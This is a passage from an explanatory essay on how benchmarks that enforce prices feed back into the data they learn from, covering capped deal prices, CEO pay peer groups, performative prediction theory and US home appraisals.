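If the parties cut every refused deal to the cap and resubmit it, 90 percent of the prices recorded in the first round are what they would have been without the cap, and the other 10 percent are exactly $36,000. The 90th percentile of that record is still $36,000, so the cap does not change.

A benchmark built only from approved prices also cannot follow a rising market. If underlying prices grow 5 percent a year for ten years, the median reaches about $16,300, and a cap based on unfiltered prices would reach about $58,700. The checker's cap stays at $36,000, because at least a tenth of its comparables are always at that price. In logarithms, ten years of growth add 0.49 to every price, so the cap falls from 1.28 to 0.79 standard deviations above the median. The share of deals held at the cap rises from 10 percent to about 21 percent.

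The cap follows the market down. If prices dropped by 20 percent for a single round, fewer than a tenth of deals would reach the cap, and the next cap would be about $28,800. If prices then recovered fully, the cap would stay at $28,800 and hold down the price of 14.5 percent of deals.

Real parties would presumably abandon some deals and reprice others. If they reprice half of them, the cap falls to about the 82nd percentile of the original market, or $24,800. It stops there because the repriced deals then make up exactly a tenth of the record, which is enough to keep the 90th percentile from falling further.

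The cap would behave differently if the checker took the mean of the logarithms of its comparables and added 1.28 standard deviations. In an unfiltered lognormal market, this formula also gives a first cap of $36,000. Repricing the most expensive deals then lowers both the mean and the spread, so the second cap is $30,800 and the third $29,300. The decline slows and ends at about $28,500, with 15 percent of deals at the cap.

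This formula does worse than the percentile rule in a stable market but eventually does better in a growing one, because the mean still reflects rising prices among the deals below the cap. With 5 percent annual growth, the share of deals at the cap levels off at about 17 percent, whereas under the percentile rule it passes 21 percent in the tenth year and keeps growing.

### When parties aim for the top of the range

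A benchmark can also rise if parties treat the cap as a target. Suppose the checker allows any price up to 20 percent above the average of its comparables, with a quarter of deals priced at that limit and the rest at the current average. The next average is 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.05 times the old one. The benchmark rises 5 percent a round, or 63 percent in ten rounds.

The parties at the limit can keep the benchmark climbing only if the other three-quarters accept each new average as the going rate. If the others kept to the original average price, the benchmark would settle where A = 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.2A, which is only 7 percent above its starting point. Whether the benchmark rises slightly once or climbs endlessly therefore depends on how closely ordinary parties follow it. Chief executive pay is the best-studied case.

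### Does benchmarking ratchet up executive pay?

Companies commonly set a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a peer group, a list of similar companies that the board approves. Benchmarking pulls pay upward in this market too, but no authority refuses high pay, so high figures are not filtered out of the data. *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky, 2010) cites a 1991 survey in which 35 percent of companies aimed for the 75th percentile of their peers and the rest for the median.

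DiPrete and colleagues point out that high targets alone would not make executive pay climb endlessly. If every company aimed for the 55th percentile of a fixed peer group, lower-paid executives would catch up and the pay distribution would then stop changing, apart from routine annual increases. They attribute the climb to "leapfrogging", in which a few executives jump to the top of their peer group within a year and their higher pay then enters other companies' comparisons. By their narrowest definition, which leaves out new chief executives and those whose results predicted high pay, about 5 percent of executives leapfrogged in a typical year.

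Researchers simulated US executive pay from 1993 to 2005, then reran the simulation with leapfroggers limited to the 75th percentile of their peers. The limit removed up to half of the growth in average pay. This estimate is rough. Companies did not have to name their peers until 2006, so the researchers had to guess the groups from industry, size and performance. The effect shrank when they assumed that boards compared their companies with larger ones.

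Boone and Paz (2023, since updated), in *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market*, used the peer groups that about 1,000 companies a year disclosed from 2006 to 2023. They looked for cases where CEO pay at a company's peers was high because those peers had themselves picked unusually well-paid comparisons. When such choices raised average pay at the peers by 10 percent, pay at the company rose by between 5.1 and 8.8 percent. Disclosed peers had a stronger effect than similar companies the board had left off the list, which suggests that the benchmarking itself passes the increase on. The method assumes that a peer's choice of comparisons is unrelated to unmeasured reasons for high pay at the company itself, which could be false if, for instance, companies with generous boards tend to choose one another.

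These estimates are well above zero but below full pass-through. If the three-quarters of parties who priced at the average in the model followed the benchmark at these rates, the benchmark would settle between 15 and 78 percent above its starting point. The top of that range exceeds the 63 percent rise that the endless climb produces in ten rounds, though the benchmark would take much longer to reach it.

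Some economists think benchmarking mainly reveals what the market already pays. Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen (2008), in *Does the use of peer groups contribute to higher pay and less efficient compensation?*, found that benchmarking has a large effect on pay, but concluded that companies generally use it to find the wage they need to keep their executives. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, attribute the whole sixfold rise in chief executives' pay from 1980 to 2003 to a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies, which compete for talent. DiPrete and colleagues cite a replication with a revised sample in which company size explains only half of the rise. They also note that Gabaix and Landier's model allows for contagion, so that if a tenth of companies set out to double their chief executives' pay, all chief executives' pay doubles.

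Pay has also fallen, which a strict ratchet would not allow. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, report that chief executives' pay fell 28 percent from 2007 to 2009, when company values fell 17 percent, and rose 22 percent over the next two years as values rose 19 percent. Benchmarking can spread cuts too. Boone and Paz cite a study in which shareholders voted against pay at one company and pay then fell at others that used it as a peer. On this evidence, benchmarking spreads pay changes between companies, but it is unsettled how much of the long rise in pay came from benchmarking.

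Its effect on the spread of pay is clearer. Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani's *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse?* (2020), a working paper since extended to 2023, found that variation in chief executives' pay across US public companies had fallen by almost 40 percent since 2007, with the highest and lowest pay both moving towards the median. They attribute this to companies increasingly choosing peers of the same industry and size and aiming for the median, under pressure from disclosure rules, shareholder votes and the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Pay did not converge in the same way at private US companies or at public companies abroad, where the disclosure rule mattered less. A price checker that based its range on the spread of recorded prices would narrow the range after such convergence, as if the market price had become more precise.

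### How much outside data stops the fall?

The downward drift in the first case stops if enough of the comparables are outside data, meaning prices that the checker's decisions have not filtered or influenced. Let w be the share of comparables from outside, and suppose they come from the original market. As before, the parties abandon refused deals and the checker replaces its comparables each round.

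A 90th-percentile cap stays the same only if a tenth of the comparables are above it. Approved deals never exceed the cap, so that tenth must come entirely from outside data, which make up a share w of the comparables. If the cap is at quantile q of the original market, a fraction 1 − q of the outside prices exceed it. The cap therefore stops moving when w(1 − q) = 0.1, or q = 1 − 0.1/w.

| Outside share of comparables | Where the cap stops | Cap in dollars there | Tenth cap |
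|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90th percentile | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| One half | 80th percentile | $23,200 | $23,200 |
| One fifth | 50th percentile | $10,000 | $12,600 |
| One tenth | Never | – | $9,400 |
| None | Never | – | $6,800 |

Even when outside prices make up half of the record, the cap loses more than a third of its value. When they make up one-tenth, the cap keeps falling towards zero, because every outside price would have to exceed it to hold it in place. The share needed to stop the fall depends on the percentile the checker uses. With a 95th-percentile cap, any outside share above one-twentieth eventually stops it.

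The formula also assumes that outside payers would pay the same as the payers under review. If they would pay less, for honest reasons or not, the cap settles at a lower price. For NIL Go, this assumption matters more than the share of outside data because none of its comparables go through the price test.

AI training has a similar threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a model trained only on its own output is unstable, while one that also trains on real data can tolerate a limited share of its own output. The limit varies by task, and the review recommends mixing in real data at every round. Many proposed remedies assume that developers can tell real data from generated data, an assumption that *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* calls unrealistic. A price checker has the same difficulty telling ordinary contracts from those the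 parties shaped to fit the cap.

### Simulated price models

Published simulations use richer models than the four cases above. The closest one is in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, where Khritankov (2021) used a standard Boston housing dataset to simulate a service that shows buyers and sellers an estimated price for each home. Users either settled on a price close to the estimate or ignored it and traded at the original price. Each sale replaced the oldest one in the record, and the model retrained at regular intervals.

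When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's R², which measures how well predictions match outcomes, rose towards 1, a perfect match. R² rose because the test data increasingly consisted of prices that users had copied from the model, with a little noise, not because the model had learned anything new about houses. When fewer than half of users followed the estimates, R² sometimes stayed below 1 or fell.

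*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives conditions under which repeated training either shrinks a model's errors to nothing or spreads them without limit. The rising R² in Khritankov's simulation is an example of shrinking errors.

Prices in a simulated market can also drift upwards without anyone trying to raise them. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets, 2026) simulates a housing market in which buyers estimate a home's value with errors that average zero, sellers take the highest bid, and the winning bids feed into the next round of valuations. The highest of several bids usually comes from someone who has overestimated the home. With five bidders whose errors are spread evenly between minus 15 and plus 15 percent, the winner bids 10 percent too much on average. In the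 full simulation, home values rose by about 4 percent a round when the numbers of buyers and sellers stayed fixed, and more slowly when buyers and sellers entered or left in response to prices. In the first case, by contrast, the benchmark falls because refusals remove the highest prices.

Buyers in that simulation know only the last round's prices. Fu and colleagues, who found that Zillow's errors die out, instead simulated 10,000 comparable homes with a baseline price that would hold without Zillow's estimates. They then raised the estimates by 20 percent on average. Asking and sale prices jumped, but each new sale brought some of the baseline price back into Zillow's data, and the jump disappeared after about 60 weeks.

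## When does repeated updating settle, and is the settled value right?

Some feedback loops die out, as Zillow's errors did, while others continue, like the cap that never stopped falling when refused deals were left out of the record. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that started the field, gives a general condition for when such loops settle, which depends mainly on how strongly the data respond to the model.

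### How a $300 discount becomes $1,500

Suppose sponsors and athletes base a price partly on the deal's underlying value to them, v, and partly on the checker's benchmark, B, then subtract a small discount, d, to make approval more likely. If they give the benchmark weight b, the average price is (1 − b)v + bB − d.

If v = $10,000, b = 0.8 and d = $300, and the benchmark starts at the true value of $10,000, the average price is $9,700. If the checker replaces its comparables at each update, $9,700 becomes the benchmark, and the next average is $2,000 + $7,760 − $300 = $9,460, followed by $9,268.

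Each fall is 80 percent of the one before, so the falls add up to $300 + $240 + $192 + … = $1,500, and the benchmark settles at $8,500. Feedback has multiplied the $300 discount by five. In general, the benchmark settles at v − d/(1 − b). At $8,500 it also predicts prices without bias, since 0.2 × $10,000 + 0.8 × $8,500 − $300 = $8,500. If the parties had instead added $300 to each deal, the benchmark would have settled at $11,500.

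| Weight on the benchmark (b) | Multiplier | Benchmark after one update | Where it settles | Updates to get nine-tenths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $9,700 | $9,700 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $9,700 | $9,400 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $9,700 | $8,500 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $9,700 | $7,000 | 22 |
| 1 | No limit | $9,700 | Never | – |

The first update is the same in every row, so it can be used to estimate the discount but not the multiplier. When b is high, small errors in b also change the multiplier a lot. Boone and Paz's estimates of how far executive pay follows peers' pay run from 0.51 to 0.88, which would mean a multiplier from 2 to 8. For NIL Go, b would be how closely unassociated sponsors follow the model's ranges. It could be low, since sponsors are free to ignore the ranges.

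### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe the market's response with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would appear if the checker used model θ. In the price example, the model is the benchmark, and D(B) is the spread of prices parties agree on when the benchmark is B. A loss function scores the model's errors, for instance by squaring the difference between each price and the benchmark. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that appear when it is used.

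Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced by using the last one. It stops changing the model when it reaches a performatively stable one, which is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A stable model need not be performatively optimal. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Say the chance is 60 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 62.5 percent is stable, because it makes the chance exactly 62.5 percent. The optimal forecast is 66.7 percent, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3 percent of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which outweighs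 the error from overstating the chance.

In the price example, $8,500 is both the stable and the optimal benchmark, because the benchmark can match the average price exactly, and changing it shifts all prices together without changing their spread. The benchmark with the lowest performative risk is therefore still $1,500 below what the deals are worth.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure that movement as the smallest average shift that would turn one set of data into the other. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, describes how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss at a data point can change when that point moves by one unit.

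Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The data's sensitivity to the model, ε, must be below the ratio of the loss's strong convexity, γ, to its smoothness, β. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition in the price example is b < 1, and the distance to $8,500 shrinks by a fifth each round.

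The same condition explains the two outcomes when a quarter of parties aimed for the top of the range. If the other parties followed the benchmark, raising it by $1 raised prices by $1.05, so the benchmark climbed endlessly. If they did not, the same increase raised prices by only 30 cents, so the benchmark settled.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound can be too loose to be useful. If prices in the example range from zero to $20,000, L is 40,000 and the bound is $32,000, which is more than the whole price range, even though the actual gap is zero.

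Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the gap can also be as large as possible. In a simple version of their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data point z always equals 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, so each retraining moves the model closer to the worst one available. In this example that happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the theorem still guarantees convergence. The price example avoids this problem, even with b = 0.8, because the benchmark shifts every price by the same amount. Miller and colleagues prove that for responses of this general kind, performative risk can remain well behaved however strong the effect.

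### When the condition fails

If sensitivity reaches or exceeds γ/β, retraining may never settle. With b = 1 in the price example, the parties ignore the underlying value and the benchmark falls by $300 at every update. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond.

If a small change in the benchmark can make prices jump, there may be no stable model. Suppose sponsors pay $12,000 when the benchmark is below $10,000, because the athlete looks cheap, and $8,000 otherwise. No benchmark then equals the prices it produces, and retraining on the latest prices alternates between $8,000 and $12,000.

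A percentile cap can have the opposite problem of too many stable values. The loss that a percentile minimizes consists of two straight lines, so it is neither strongly convex nor smooth, and the theorem does not cover it. In the earlier model where parties cut refused deals to the cap, the first cap was $36,000. Any lower cap would also have reproduced itself, because more than a tenth of the recorded prices would then be exactly at that cap. A checker that started with a cap of $15,000 would get $15,000 again each time it was retrained, so retraining would never correct a wrong starting value.

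### A benchmark that its own data cannot refute

When the benchmark in the price example settles at $8,500, the prices the checker observes also average $8,500, so its errors average zero and retraining produces the same benchmark. The benchmark would be wrong only for a market that the checker never observes.

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined it in 1993 as one in which each player's beliefs are correct about what happens but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The more familiar Nash equilibrium also requires players to be right about the untried moves. Here, the untried move is to stop checking prices. The belief that the market pays $8,500 persists because nobody tests what the market would pay without the checks.

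Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes a similar point about calibrated forecasts, where events given a 70 percent chance, for example, happen 70 percent of the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect the outcome. But the resulting data look as though the forecasts were good and had no influence on events.

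Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the forecast sets an event's chance of happening, which is always 1 percentage point closer to 50 percent than the forecast itself. A forecast of zero gives the event a 1 percent chance, and its average squared error is only 0.01. The calibrated forecast is about 50 percent, and its average squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Someone who checked only calibration would prefer the 50 percent forecast.

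Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that anyone can verify stability by retraining a model on the data collected after its deployment, whereas verifying optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform once deployed. Testing whether the benchmark matches what the market would be without enforcement requires still more information. If the checker in the price example tried a second benchmark, it could work out that b is 0.8, but it could not separate the parties' underlying value from their discount.

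### Learning, steering and performative power

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering follows from splitting performative risk into two parts, the new model's loss on today's data and the change in that loss once the data have responded to the model.

In the price example, the average price is $9,700 when the benchmark is $10,000. A new benchmark of $9,700 matches today's average exactly, so it is perfect as learning, but once the checker adopts it, the average falls to $9,460 and the benchmark is $240 too high. A benchmark of $8,500 is $1,200 below today's average. If the checker adopts it, the average falls to $8,500 and the error disappears, so all of the benchmark's accuracy comes from steering prices. Repeated retraining reaches the same $8,500 in small steps, each of which looks like learning.

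How far a predictor can steer the market depends on its position in it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that a firm could cause with any action open to it. If the checker in the example could move its benchmark by up to $1,000 in either direction, its performative power over prices would be $800 per deal. If only one deal in ten responded, it would be $80.

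A firm with no performative power can only fit its model to the world as it is, much as a small wheat farmer must accept the market price. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in a simple model of competition, a monopolist has the most performative power, tailoring predictions to individuals increases it, and two firms offering identical services have none. By these criteria, NIL Go should have considerable performative power, because athletes cannot take their deals to a rival clearinghouse and its ranges depend on each athlete's own reach and performance. But the feedback loop depends on its power over unassociated sponsors, which is probably much weaker.

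Performative power also doesn't measure whether a firm uses its power well. A checker has high performative power whether it removes $9,000 gifts from booster contracts or pushes honest prices down by $9,000.

### Convergence without conditions

Until recently, theorists could prove convergence only when the data responded weakly to the model, so regulators could have taken some comfort from seeing it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed that restriction for every online algorithm that has no regret. An online algorithm updates its model as data arrive. It has no regret if its average loss eventually gets arbitrarily close to, or falls below, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many standard methods qualify, including gradient descent and, for squared error, retraining on all past data.

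Farina and Perdomo proved that any such algorithm reaches performative stability whatever the distribution map, even if the data respond strongly or in sudden jumps. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the models the algorithm has used, so the last model need not be stable. The mixture is needed because a single stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

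In the earlier example, sponsors pay either $12,000 or $8,000. If the checker averages all prices to date instead of using only the latest, the benchmark stops jumping and approaches $10,000. As guaranteed, no fixed benchmark would have fitted the past prices better, but no deal took place at $10,000, and every prediction is wrong by about $2,000.

Farina and Perdomo see the result as explaining why common training methods do not cause runaway feedback. That is fair for prediction error, but prices can still run away. Suppose again that b = 1 and the checker averages all prices to date, starting from one batch at $10,000. Each new price is $300 below the benchmark, so the benchmark keeps falling, by about $1,260 in the first 100 updates and more and more slowly after that. Over the long run, its errors are no larger than those of the best fixed benchmark, so the algorithm has no regret. The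 benchmark is stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition, even though it drifts away from the market's value without limit.

These algorithms converge whether or not enforcement has distorted prices, so a regulator cannot take convergence as evidence that prices are undistorted.

### Markets with memory

The basic theory assumes that a market responds to each model as if it were the first one ever used. Under that assumption, a checker could undo years of drift just by bringing back its original benchmark. But athletes and sponsors who have seen years of $8,500 contracts would probably take longer to change their minds.

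In a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj that Farina and Perdomo describe, only a fixed share of the market responds to the new model in each round. If that share is a quarter, the benchmark in the price example still settles at $8,500, but it falls by only $75 at the first update and takes 14 updates to get halfway, compared with 4 when everyone responds. Farina and Perdomo's result extends to markets with any kind of memory, but for those markets it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the whole history.

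The checker's own record can provide the memory instead. If the checker adds each round's prices to a starting batch from before enforcement and never discards any, the benchmark still settles at $8,500, but it takes about 45 updates to get halfway there. At NIL Go's pace of four updates a year, that is 11 years. An auditor who saw almost no movement between quarters could easily conclude that there was no drift.

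Prices that ignore the benchmark do change where it settles. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data in which a share α comes from a source that the model cannot affect. Retraining then converges if ε < γ/((1 − α)β), a looser condition than when the model affects all the data. If a fifth of the comparables in the price example were outside data with an average price of $10,000, the benchmark would settle at about $9,330, less than half as far from the true value as it would without them. If half were outside data, it would settle at $9,750. Even with b = 1, some outside data would make the benchmark settle.

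Outside data help less when the outside market is moving. Lee and Zrnic used a dataset of 30,000 people to simulate a lender that repeatedly retrained a credit model while some applicants adjusted their finances to raise their scores. Adding applicants who did not respond to the model improved its results when that group stayed the same. When the group changed at random each round, a larger share of these applicants made the results worse, because each model was fitted to a group that had already been replaced.

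### When the aim is not accuracy

The theorems define how good a model is by its loss, which usually measures prediction error. The most accurate benchmark can be the worst one for a regulator that wants fair prices. The table compares three benchmarks in the price example, each held fixed.

| Benchmark | Average price that results | Benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|
| $8,500 | $8,500 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $9,700 | $300 |
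| $10,375 | $10,000 | $375 |

Of the three benchmarks, $8,500 matches the prices paid exactly, but it also leads to the lowest prices. A benchmark equal to the true value of $10,000 is always $300 above the prices paid. To bring prices up to $10,000, the checker would have to use $10,375, which is neither what the deals are worth nor what anyone pays. A vendor that chose among the three by how closely they match prices paid would recommend $8,500.

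Perdomo points out that the theory also allows a loss that rewards a model for producing a particular outcome instead of predicting it, so a regulator could write one that penalizes the distance between actual prices and fair ones. But to calculate that loss, the regulator would need to know the fair price, which the benchmark is supposed to estimate. The theory is more useful to a regulator that has chosen a price norm, as Colorado's legislators did for payday loans, because the target is then known.

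Much of the drift may also be intended. Suppose $1,000 of the $10,000 was a gift to the team, so the fair price is $9,000. Starting from $10,000, the benchmark falls to about $9,114 at the fourth update and $8,992 at the fifth. By then enforcement has removed almost exactly the right amount, but the checker can't tell this from its data, so retraining continues and the benchmark settles $500 below the fair price.

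## Do home sale prices follow the appraisals meant to measure them?

The theory shows that a feedback loop's strength depends on how closely prices follow the benchmark. Researchers can estimate this for US homes because mortgage lenders have required independent appraisals for decades, and the records now include sales that fell through.

Most homebuyers borrow against the home, so the lender wants to know what it would sell for if the buyer stopped paying. After the buyer and seller sign a contract, the lender orders an appraisal, an independent estimate of the home's market value. Appraisers usually use a method called sales comparison. They inspect the home, pick similar homes that sold nearby and recently, adjust those homes' prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and combine the adjusted prices into one value. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *Home Purchase Appraisals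 in Minority Neighborhoods*, describe how much discretion this leaves. Appraisers must use at least three completed sales and most often use five, but no formula governs how they combine the adjusted prices, and they don't report how much weight they gave each sale. The researchers work at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders.

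Lenders base a mortgage on the contract price or the appraised value, whichever is lower. *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (Fout and Yao, 2016) gives the example of a buyer who has $20,000, agrees to pay $100,000, and can borrow at most 80 percent of the home's value. If the appraisal is $80,000, the largest loan falls from $80,000 to $64,000. The sale then fails unless the buyer finds another $16,000, the seller cuts the price to $84,000, or they split the difference. An appraisal above the contract price doesn't change the loan, so this rule can lower a price but not raise it.

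Lenders value a home at the lower of its price and its appraisal, which biases values downward even if everyone is honest. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the price and the appraisal are each right on average, the lower of the two is too low on average by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them. If that standard deviation is 5 percent, the lender would undervalue homes by 2 percent on average.

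### Most appraisals confirm the price

The downward bias rarely matters, because appraisers usually know the contract price and seldom report a lower value. Calem and colleagues studied 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015, and Grodzicki and colleagues studied 7.5 million appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Both samples include sales that later fell through. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, compared pairs of appraisals of the same home in which only one appraiser knew the price.

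| Appraisals | Below contract price | Equal to it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grodzicki and colleagues, price known | 8.3% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Calem and colleagues, price known | 6% | 30% | 64% |
| Eriksen and colleagues, price known | 7.3% | 19.2% | 73.5% |
| Eriksen and colleagues, same homes, price unknown | 55.3% | 3.0% | 41.7% |

Eriksen and colleagues studied 8,533 homes that Fannie Mae owned after foreclosure. Fannie Mae hired an appraiser to value each home before it had a buyer. Within six months, a second appraiser valued the unaltered home for the buyer's mortgage. The second value was 4.2 percent higher on average, after adjusting for local price growth.

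Appraisers who knew the contract price differed at each step from those who did not. The comparables they chose had an average price above the contract price in about 81 percent of cases, against 68 percent for the others. After adjustments, the share was 82 percent for appraisers who knew the price and about half for those who did not. The difference was clearest in how they weighted the comparables. When equal weights would have produced a value below the contract price, appraisers who knew the price nearly always gave more weight to the expensive comparables. They rarely did so when equal weights already supported the price.

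Foreclosed homes are unusual, but Eriksen and colleagues found almost the same final pattern in 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals, 92.4 percent of which were at or above the contract price. Fannie Mae also used the first appraisal to market the foreclosed homes, which may have influenced some contract prices.

The contract price shows what an informed buyer was willing to pay, so an appraiser has good reason to consider it. But an appraiser who used it honestly would move high and low estimates towards it equally. Calem and colleagues found that 25.6 percent of appraisals were above the price by 1 percent or less, while only 0.7 percent were below it by 1 percent or less.

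Their explanation is that an appraiser weighs the cost of losing the sale against the risk of an overvalued loan. If a is the appraiser's best estimate, v the contract price and r the reported value, the appraiser chooses r between a and v to minimize

b(v − r) + d(r − a)²

where b is the cost of each unit by which the report falls short of the price, and d sets how quickly the credit risk grows as the report rises above the best estimate. The solution is to raise the estimate by b/2d, but not above the contract price. If b/2d is $10,000 and the price is $200,000, an honest estimate of $194,000 becomes $200,000 and one of $185,000 becomes $195,000. The report never reveals the $194,000.

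The model predicts that appraisals will confirm the agreed price more often where a low value would do the most damage. Mortgage insurance costs jump when a loan exceeds 80, 90 or 95 percent of the home's value, so a low appraisal would push a buyer borrowing exactly one of these shares over the threshold. Appraisals were low for 5 percent of loans at these thresholds and 9 percent of other loans. Buyers at the thresholds also seem to bid less, which would explain part of the gap, but Calem and colleagues estimate that the difference in bidding is too small to explain all of it.

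*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* describes another way some appraisers justify a high contract price. They list fewer features for a comparable home than they list for the same home in other appraisals, which makes the home under review look more valuable by comparison. Highly leveraged borrowers whose appraisals contained such inconsistencies were 9.8 percent more likely to fall seriously behind on their loans.

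When an appraiser confirms an inflated price, the sale is recorded at that price and can support the next inflated one. Eriksen and colleagues think appraisers could have slowed the housing boom of the mid-2000s by refusing to support the highest bids. In 2007, 98 percent of appraisals were at or above the sale price. At the time, lenders could choose their appraisers and withhold work from those who gave low values. A 2009 code banned lenders from pressing appraisers for a target value. The share of appraisals at or above the sale price fell to 94 percent that year but returned to 96 percent by 2015. Doerner, Seiler and Suandi (2025), in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, found that 89.2 percent of appraisals still matched or exceeded the contract price.

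Appraisals that only confirm sale prices do not create a feedback loop, because a check that approves nearly every price leaves the market as it would be without it. Any overpricing began with the buyers and sellers.

### When an appraisal comes in low

Low appraisals do change prices. Fout and Yao examined 285,494 purchase appraisals in the 20 largest US metropolitan areas from September 2011 to August 2012 and matched them to the eventual sales, if any. They counted an appraisal as low if it was at least 2 percent below the contract price.

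About 8.2 percent of appraisals were low, more than twice the share among completed purchase loans in recent years. The difference is an example of selective labels, because records of completed loans leave out sales that fell through after a low appraisal and show the renegotiated price for many of the other sales with low appraisals.

| Outcome within 90 days | After a low appraisal | After other appraisals |
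|---|---|---|
| Sale at a reduced price | 51% | 8% |
| No sale | 32% | 25% |

Only about 15 percent of buyers and sellers went ahead on the original terms after a low appraisal. For every 1 percent by which the appraisal fell short of the contract price, the final price dropped by 0.5 percent.

A low appraisal could just mean that the buyer had offered too much. Fout and Yao found that low appraisals were far more likely when Fannie Mae's own valuation model also gave a figure below the contract price. But when they left out those cases, low appraisals still led to renegotiation at similar rates. However, their controls for the home's condition are coarse, so a defect the appraiser noticed could have lowered both the appraisal and the price.

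Fout and Yao estimate that low appraisals reduced average prices in the 20 areas by about 0.2 percent and the number of sales by about 0.3 percent. The reduced prices then become comparables for later appraisals. They did not study how this affects later appraisals, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect.

The weight on the benchmark, b, is how far prices fall when the benchmark falls by $1. If every comparable sold for $1 less, appraisals would fall by up to $1. Prices would fall by about 50 cents in the 8.2 percent of sales with low appraisals and would not change in the others. The average price would fall by about 4 cents, so b would be about 0.04. Feedback would then multiply an initial error by about 1.04, compared with 5 in the earlier price example, where b was 0.8. In Las Vegas, where 23 percent of appraisals were low, the multiplier would be about 1.13.

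This estimate covers only the appraisal channel. Buyers and sellers also look at recent sales when they negotiate, and an error can spread that way without an appraiser.

By the same calculation, the check matters more in a boom. According to the FHFA, between 7 and 9 percent of appraisals a year were below the contract price from 2013 to 2020, but 15 percent were in 2021 and 12 percent in 2022, when prices rose quickly. Comparables are always somewhat old, and appraisers often fail to adjust them for price growth since the sale. If a home sold for $300,000 six months ago and local prices have since risen 8 percent, an identical home would now sell for about $324,000, and an appraiser who skips the adjustment would value it about 7 percent too low. Appraisals therefore hold back some prices in a boom, like the simulated cap that could not follow a growing market, although buyers with enough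 cash can ignore them.

### Neighborhoods with too few sales

William Lang and Leonard Nakamura described a different loop in 1993, in which appraisals affect how many homes sell. Ding, who tested the theory in Detroit, explains that it treats each sale as an "information externality" because the sale helps lenders judge later loans in the neighborhood, but the buyer isn't rewarded for this.

The argument has four steps:

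1. Appraisers infer a neighborhood's price level from recent sales, each of which is an imperfect guide.
2. With fewer sales, the estimate is less precise, and a home is more likely to be worth less than its loan.
3. Lenders protect themselves by refusing more loans or demanding larger down payments.
4. Fewer people can then buy, which leaves next year's appraisers with even fewer sales.

A small invented model shows why a neighborhood's history matters. Sale prices vary around the neighborhood's true price level with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The average of n sales therefore has a standard error of 20/√n percent, and lenders require a down payment of twice that. With no down payment, 49 households would buy each year, and each percentage point of down payment deters three of them. The table follows two neighborhoods with identical homes and would-be buyers, one starting with 12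 sales and the other with 8.

| Year | Sales in first neighborhood | Next year's down payment | Sales in second neighborhood | Next year's down payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11.5% | 8 | 14.1% |
| 2 | 14 | 10.6% | 7 | 15.6% |
| 3 | 17 | 9.6% | 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 20 | 8.9% | 0 | – |

The first neighborhood settles at 25 sales a year and a down payment of 8 percent, while the second loses its mortgage market entirely. The dividing line between these outcomes is 9 sales. The model produces this split without assuming that anyone is prejudiced or irrational. Real neighborhoods have some protection against this collapse because appraisers can use older or more distant sales and some buyers pay cash.

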